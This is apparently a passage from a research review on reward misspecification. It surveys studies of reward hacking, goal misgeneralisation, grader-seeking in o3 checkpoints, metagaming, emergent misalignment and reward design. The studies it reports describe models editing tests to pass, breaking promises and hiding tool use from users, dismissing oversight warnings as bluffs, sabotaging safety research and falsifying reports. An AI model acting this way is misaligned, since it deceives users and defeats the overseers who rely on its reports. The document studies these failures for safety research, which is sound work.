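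Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The result would be just as worrying, since it would fit the prediction that a flaw does more damage as the agent becomes more capable. But that possibility makes it harder to tell how much reasoning training changed what the models were inclined to do.

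*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that can run code and edit files, found a change in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had a substantially higher rate of reward hacking than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks.

Other researchers have trained models in faulty environments themselves, which gives more direct evidence about cause. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. Both models reliably learned to exploit the rewards and continued to do so in environments with a different structure, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

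By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that across many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit the rewards very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. An agent may not learn an exploit even when one is available, as with the cleaning robot that never tries Sham.

### Exploits that leave performance intact

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, found that a model's work doesn't always get worse when it exploits a loophole, so developers may not notice. The researchers built four environments, each with a different loophole. In the first, the model could follow a rule in some contexts and not in others. The second scored answers with a flawed measure of quality. In the third, the model could interfere with its own reward,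 and in the fourth, it assessed its own work.

Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. In some cases, the exploit became more common while ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only performance would not have noticed the problem.

The exploits also carried over to other tasks, though in limited ways. When the researchers trained other models on a capable model's outputs, those models could pick up its exploits, so a faulty reward can affect models that were never trained on it. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it.

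This is evidence that damage can spread and go unnoticed, but the environments were small and controlled, and nothing in them resembled the catastrophe in the theorem. The measured rates also do not show whether harm grows in proportion to the error, as those who favour refinement might hope, or suddenly, as in the three-state environment. To find out, researchers would have to vary the size of the error and measure the resulting loss against the true goal.

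### Testing the two remedies

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also tested remedies on models already in use, including refining the specification by telling the model not to use the particular exploit that the setting allowed. This lowered the average rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to 0 in a setting about recording sales, but much less in the programming settings. The instructions were more precise than a real designer's could be, because the researchers had built the exploits and knew what to forbid.

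Another remedy was to give the model an acceptable way out of an impossible task, such as skipping it. In a data-entry setting, this brought the rate below 3% for all models except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well for programming. Across the settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced the rates for models from OpenAI and xAI but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher.

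The researchers came closest to limiting optimisation when they had the models reason less. All six models tested this way exploited less often with low reasoning effort than with high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the exploits. With no reasoning at all, the two Claude models exploited at least as often as with high effort. However, shortening a trained model's reasoning is a weak test of the theory, because it leaves in place whatever the model learned when its developers optimised the reward.

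## What trained agents turn out to pursue

Suppose the cleaning robot finishes training having cleaned every room and broken nothing. It may be trying to clean rooms, to satisfy its grader (the code, model or person that assigns its score), or to achieve something else that always accompanied clean rooms during training. It would have earned the same rewards with any of these goals, so the designers can't tell from its training record which one it has.

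### The agent that ran right

The agent that kept going to a coin's old spot comes from one of the first clear experiments on this problem, which used a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles and went to the right-hand end of the level.

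The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because an agent that keeps its abilities can cause much worse outcomes than one that merely gets stuck.

Their formal definition has to infer a goal from behaviour. For a path τ through the environment, let p_agent(τ) be the probability that something maximising a reward would take that path, averaged over the rewards it might be maximising. Let p_device(τ) be the same probability for policies that maximise nothing in particular. An agent misgeneralises if it gets little reward in the new environment and, on average,

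p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a mechanical habit. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal R:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

An agent like this can look more successful than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

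Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them, even those it didn't need, before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, although the reward function rewarded only opening chests.

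Designers can often fix these failures by varying the training environment. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. A maze agent was harder to fix. It had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. In each case, the researchers already knew they had to separate the object from its usual location.

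### Models that can edit their reward

Varying the training environment works less well if the agent has learned to pursue reward itself. If an agent has learned to run to a wall because the coin was always there, designers can move the coin and reward the agent for following it. But if they try to reward an agent for putting their wishes above its reward, an agent that seeks reward will do whatever earns the new reward, and its goal won't have changed.

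One way to look for such an agent is to give models a chance to tamper with their reward. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), and the models rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of cases. Turner puts the count at 8 in 33,000. He considers this good evidence for his prediction that agents won't spontaneously come to pursue mainly reward, because the reward function was plainly broken and the models nearly always left it unchanged.

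The result is reassuring about tampering, at least for the models of the time. It is less informative about reward-seeking in general, because a model can choose whatever it expects to score well without changing the code that computes the score. Turner acknowledges that the experiment didn't test this, and that researchers had no reliable way to find out why an AI system took a particular action.

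### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method for answering part of this question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor on the model in use.

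Behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model pursuing either will act the same way. The model's written reasoning helps only sometimes, because a model may act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its actions. Researchers could also state in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user prefers another, but capable models may recognise this as a test. For example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

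Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. Afterwards, the model tends to answer questions and act as though it believes the claim. In one invented transcript, a speaker at an OpenAI staff meeting explains that the company's leaders see double quotation marks in code as a reflection of its core values. The documents cover only what people and graders prefer and never show an AI system following those preferences, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them.

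Teaching a model a single belief was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks and starts to use them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. After training on documents about a European law that required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style.

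The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other and training two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks, and that the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the result as

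grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each party the same number of documents, about 4,600, and almost exactly the same amount of text.

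### What changed as o3 trained

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints are from when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before any safety training.

The experiment began with three harmless choices of coding style and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs. This took 36 newly trained models for each o3 checkpoint, all tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader, which suggests that o3 had become more responsive to graders in particular and not to authority in general. The increase in the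 grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The more worrying experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In a test called Broken Promises, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task but can get the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The figures are the share of trials in which the agent broke its promise.

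| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare odds. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint.

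The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the documents about completion didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, possibly because both sets made honesty more prominent. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

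In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeds. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that giving up would make them fail. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where an agent faces a penalty unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

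A later checkpoint might show a larger gap because it learns the documents better, or because it reasons for longer and so is more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none accounted for the change, but their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A small gap in a new model would also be hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably.

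### Checking the measurement

A method for measuring what a model pursues needs to be tested on models whose aims are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it measured the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but the result also means that a developer who tested only one model couldn't be sure which party it favoured if the measured gap between parties was small.

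For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing coding tests the models could edit. Both had learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The difference fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly.

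Editing test files has nothing to do with coding style, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain these increases. The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. Turner is right that an exploit doesn't by itself show that a model is pursuing reward, but this result suggests that rewarding exploits can make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences.

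### Reasoning about graders

The models' written reasoning provides other evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied this reasoning in checkpoints from the same o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fill in a company's safety log might reason about how a program will score its answer.

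This stage of training included no alignment tasks, yet the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 20.6% of samples from such tests, up from 2%. Metagaming in the broader sense also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming increased steadily on the falsified-reports test while reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

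*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The prompt asks for an even number but also contains stray data indicating that odd numbers earn reward. The late checkpoint chose the odd number more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it did, after reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

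Metagaming is not itself misbehaviour, and the rate of misaligned actions didn't consistently rise with it. After later safety training, metagaming on the falsified-reports test fell from 54.9% of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the finished o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On another test, in which a model might deliberately answer badly to avoid losing its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

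Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it can exploit them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, it acted differently and earned less reward in training. The representation therefore affected the model's behaviour, whether or not its written reasoning mentioned a grader.

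Explicit metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's sampled turns.

### The same reward under a different description

The best-known evidence that training instructions affect what a model learns from reward comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained language models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models learned to cheat. The same models then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misbehaviour.

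MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented cheating from leading to broad misalignment by stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique in four settings where models learn by imitating example answers. In one, the examples were programs written to pass a single visible test without solving the problem. Asking for such programs in the training prompts made the model cheat less and solve more problems correctly when later prompts left out the request. But the technique can be sensitive to wording. In a mathematics task meant to reduce flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

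*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's main result using reinforcement learning on an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its 103 programming problems had incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, scoring 0.25 to 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment that runs from 0 to 1. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

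Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak favourably of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than with no inoculation. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. The model didn't already connect cheating with a particular style of moral reasoning, and documents that linked the two did influence what it later learned.

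OpenAI and Apollo also relied on synthetic documents, so this result raises doubts about how deeply their models held the beliefs they were given. If a copy kept its old beliefs about graders, the measured gap would tend to be too small. That wouldn't easily explain a gap of 78 points, since the two copies clearly acted on different beliefs.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, had mixed results. Its four open-weight models learned to cheat in most conditions, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One small model tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5% of the time. In a comparison of six training prompts on one model, inoculation had no clear benefit, and inoculation prompts produced the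 worst results on two of the tests. Some models also wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then cheated, which could make misalignment harder to detect. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to exploit their rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned. Together, these results suggest that the spread of misalignment depends on conditions that researchers haven't yet identified.

Inoculation can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when given a prompt that resembled the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. These models learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over fully to reinforcement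 learning.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem when they mixed bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. As with the coin, the test revealed what the model had learned only when it changed the right detail, in this case the kind of trip.

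Developers can also try to establish good character before reinforcement learning begins. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the constitution also learned to cheat at coding, but on a very different set of written tasks they cheated about half as often as the model without it. The constitution seems to have limited how far the cheating spread beyond the coding tasks.

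### Turner's conditions for being wrong

To refute Turner's prediction about reward, a published result must show a system trained by reinforcement learning choosing reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks, when it can't have both. This preference must come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

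His second prediction accounts for the possibility that models are imitating a stereotype of AI. To refute the prediction, a result must meet all the conditions above and also show that the stereotype isn't the cause. One way would be to repeat the experiment with a model trained only on text that doesn't mention AI.

The o3 results do not meet these conditions. In Broken Promises, the agent that followed the grader also completed its task, so it never had to choose between them. The odd-even number test comes closer, because the agent can earn the supposed reward only by disobeying the user, but it is one artificial task. Neither experiment tested whether the model would tamper with its reward. The results do count against Turner's view of where the tendency comes from, because nobody had taught the checkpoints to favour graders and the grader gap grew during ordinary reinforcement learning.

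Turner also warns that when a model writes about getting "high reward", it may only mean doing well. The experiment with two copies largely answers this objection, since changing what the model believed about the grader changed what it did. But the experiment can't show why the model cares about the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, want it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

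A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argued that a model with long-term plans wouldn't reveal them by following such an obvious hint. One of the researchers replied that the model might expect no serious consequences, since developers rarely respond to this kind of misbehaviour with retraining extensive enough to remove a deeper goal. The researcher added that a model without safety training has little reason to hide anything. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

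OpenAI did not release the o3 checkpoints, and the finished o3 followed the reward hint less often. But the public release of gpt-oss-120b already had the 33-point grader gap before Redwood trained it to cheat. That gap concerned only coding style, where following the grader harms nobody.

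## How well people can write objectives down

Even an agent that pursued its reward function exactly would do only as well as that function was written. People usually write reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

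### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

To test how well people can write objectives down, Booth and colleagues asked 30 participants to train an agent in a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning, though all but one were students.

The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, a training algorithm and its settings.

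It is easy to state a correct reward, which is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the correct reward did. It did for 83% of the rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked for any layout, so 53% of them failed.

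### Scoring moments instead of totals

Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good they were and chose numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

But the agent maximises the sum of these numbers, and it can collect 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water and drinking. The food may be nine steps away, in which case the agent has only a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of reaching it before thirst returns. Once it is both hungry and thirsty, it loses 1 on every step back to the water. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

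The cleaning robot's designers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a shift lasts 60 minutes and they score each minute by how well things are going. A minute of cleaning gets 1. A minute with an empty container gets 0.5 because the robot is ready to work, and a minute with a full container gets −1 because the robot must empty the container before it can clean.

Under Careful, the robot cleans six rooms at ten minutes each: four minutes cleaning, four carrying the full container to the bin and two returning with it empty. Each room earns 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, so the shift earns 6. A robot that stands beside the bin all shift with an empty container earns 60 × 0.5 = 30. The designers ranked the activities sensibly, but the best policy under their reward is to do nothing. If they gave 1 for each clean room and 0 for everything else, Careful would earn 6 and standing by the bin would earn 0.

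Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Even participants who knew about the problem could make this mistake. One warned that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for exactly that condition. With the food and water in opposite corners, the agent's best policy was to remain hungry.

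### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to one algorithm. The designer keeps whichever reward works best in the tests, but that reward may work badly with another algorithm or with different settings of the same one.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty with the Q-learning algorithm and ranked them by how well the agents did during training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the reward functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger for roughly 3 to 10 steps per game with a discount factor of 0.99, and roughly 43 to 51 with 0.8.

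Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant had discarded a reward that led agents to average about 28 steps without hunger and submitted one that led them to average 0.2.

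The figure of 15 probably overstates the problem in practice. A difference of four steps per game was enough to count, and each submitted reward could lose with any of three algorithms. Overfitting still matters for research, because a comparison between two algorithms is unfair if someone tuned the reward to one of them. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn it.

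### Driving rewards that rank a crash above parking

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem and an hour is a short time, whereas researchers who publish rewards for self-driving cars have more time and more reason to be careful. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, and for nine of those they had to write to the authors for missing information.

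Their most useful test compares how a reward ranks whole trips with how people rank them. In one trip a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

Knox reproduces a reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019, which subtracts 10 for a collision and adds (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is the speed in kilometres per hour. A car travelling at 80 km/h earns 1 per step, so ten steps offset the penalty for a crash.

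A reward that passes this test can still tolerate too much risk, as Knox's reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash did. Under that reward, driving and parking are equally good when the chance of success, p, satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Any car that crashes less often than this gets a higher expected reward than a parked one.

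Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US does and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Setting a huge crash penalty can cause problems in training. To move the break-even point in the example to one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 1 million. Some training algorithms clip large rewards to a narrow range, which would remove most of the penalty. A new agent that crashes constantly might also learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

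All eight papers that described their design process also used trial and error. This probably helps. The audit found no blatant loopholes like the one in the boat race, perhaps because the designers had seen them in testing and removed them. But testing is less likely to reveal that a reward tolerates crashes too much if the agent drives well in the test.

### Hints and discounts

At least 13 of the 19 driving papers used reward shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. These are hints about how to drive, and each can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

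Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped rewards for driving in detail, and none came with a guarantee that the shaping preserved the best policy, which potential-based shaping would have provided. None of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the true reward either, so a reader couldn't tell whether a car drove badly because it had learned poorly or because the shaping terms rewarded bad driving.

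Hints can fail even when they don't create a loop. Knox describes a grid on which the agent should reach a goal quickly. A reward of −1 per step expresses this directly. A designer could instead give 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. This reward fails if someone moves the goal or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead there.

The discount can also misstate the objective. Software for self-driving cars often makes ten decisions per second. Knox calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and one 69 seconds away for a thousandth. A crash a minute from now would barely affect the return. Knox recommends leaving out the discount when a task has a natural end. If the training algorithm needs one to learn stably, designers can keep it as a separate setting that isn't part of the objective.

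But removing the discount can expose other mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents rewarded directly by human trainers. The trainers tended to give positive rewards, so an agent that valued future rewards highly could gain more by going in circles than by finishing the task.

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for each move towards a goal five moves away and 0 for each move back. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, going straight to the goal earns 1.94 and stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 1.33. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal earns 4.90 and stepping forwards and backwards earns about 50. A low γ keeps the agent from exploiting the trainer's mistake, but it also makes the agent give little weight to distant rewards.

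### A score for the ranking

The test with the crash and the parked car gives only a pass or a fail. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trips, the reward ranks the same trips by return, and a program compares the two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties,

score = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

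Suppose the cleaning robot's designers rank Careful first, Fast second and Sham last. The original reward for pick-ups reverses all three pairs and scores −1. A reward of 1 per clean room reverses only Careful and Fast, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Adding a penalty of 9 per vase raises the score to 1. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers the score to 0.33 again, because Fast falls below Sham, even though Careful still comes first.

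The score helped people choose between rewards. In four rounds, 11 practitioners picked one of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose the one that produced better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it, and they reported less mental effort when they had it. This comparison doesn't include the work of ranking the trips, because the researchers had already ranked them using the game's own measure of success.

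Writing a reward from scratch is harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Everyone could see how their weights scored both clips in each of 15 pairs, and which clip an expert preferred. Six people also saw an overall score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

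The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small its true size is very uncertain. The work was also laborious. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that learns the weights directly from the expert's choices.

### Goals and rewards for people without expertise

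People might specify objectives better in a more natural form than rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared rewards with goals, which list facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". They recruited people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course.

In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour shown. The reward was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true. Another 15 people read a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

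| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Writing, clearer videos | 5 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Writing, suitcase only, points for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

People writing goals often included facts that were true only along the way. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end. When new videos showed which facts stopped being true, most people got the goals right.

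Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can use rewards about as well as goals. The follow-up studies and the prediction task fit this conclusion, but in the main study people did much better with rewards. The marking may have contributed to that gap, since many different tables of points produce the same behaviour. Four of the 21 correct rewards also allowed behaviour that wasn't in the video.

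These results don't contradict those from Hungry Thirsty, because the three tasks involved no chance and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so nobody could make the mistake of rewarding an agent for standing at the water. In the main study, writing a reward took 1.8 times as long as writing a goal and felt like more work. Most people (87%) found goals easier to write, even though they usually got them wrong.

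### Designing a reward before anything runs

Trial and error requires repeated training, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training runs or recordings of real behaviour.

One language model plays a person with a stake in the task, and another plays a facilitator. Together they agree on a few things to measure and guess a plausible range for each. For pandemic rules, the measures might be the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then generates outcomes within those ranges and presents them in pairs, choosing pairs that the reward functions still under consideration would rank differently. A judge picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program fits weights to these choices.

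The researchers tested the method on simulated lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. In one version, a language model acted as the judge, using a written description of the objective. For insulin treatment that put health risks first, the resulting reward had an alignment score of 0.85. When the researchers gave a language model the same description and asked it to write a reward directly, the score was 0.27. With a much more detailed description, it was 0.21. The method did worse in one of the traffic tests, where it scored about 0, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model to write the reward.

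No human judged any of the pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that many of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, and they don't know whether people can compare such outcomes sensibly.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a similar process for non-experts. The designers first ask why each objective matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve "minimise time", so the reward needs to include only time. Once the designers have chosen what to measure, they answer "would you rather" questions, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining weights.

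Suppose the right penalty for the cleaning robot breaking a vase is somewhere between 0 and 16 clean rooms. Would the designers accept one broken vase in return for eight more clean rooms? If not, the penalty is above 8, and the next question is about 12. Four answers narrow the penalty to a range one clean room wide.

This method is very efficient if the answers are right. No question covers anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake. If the designers answer the first question wrongly, every later question will be about the wrong half of the range. People's choices are noisy, as Knox and colleagues found with their delivery game, so the method needs a test with real users, which Shi and Knox haven't yet run.

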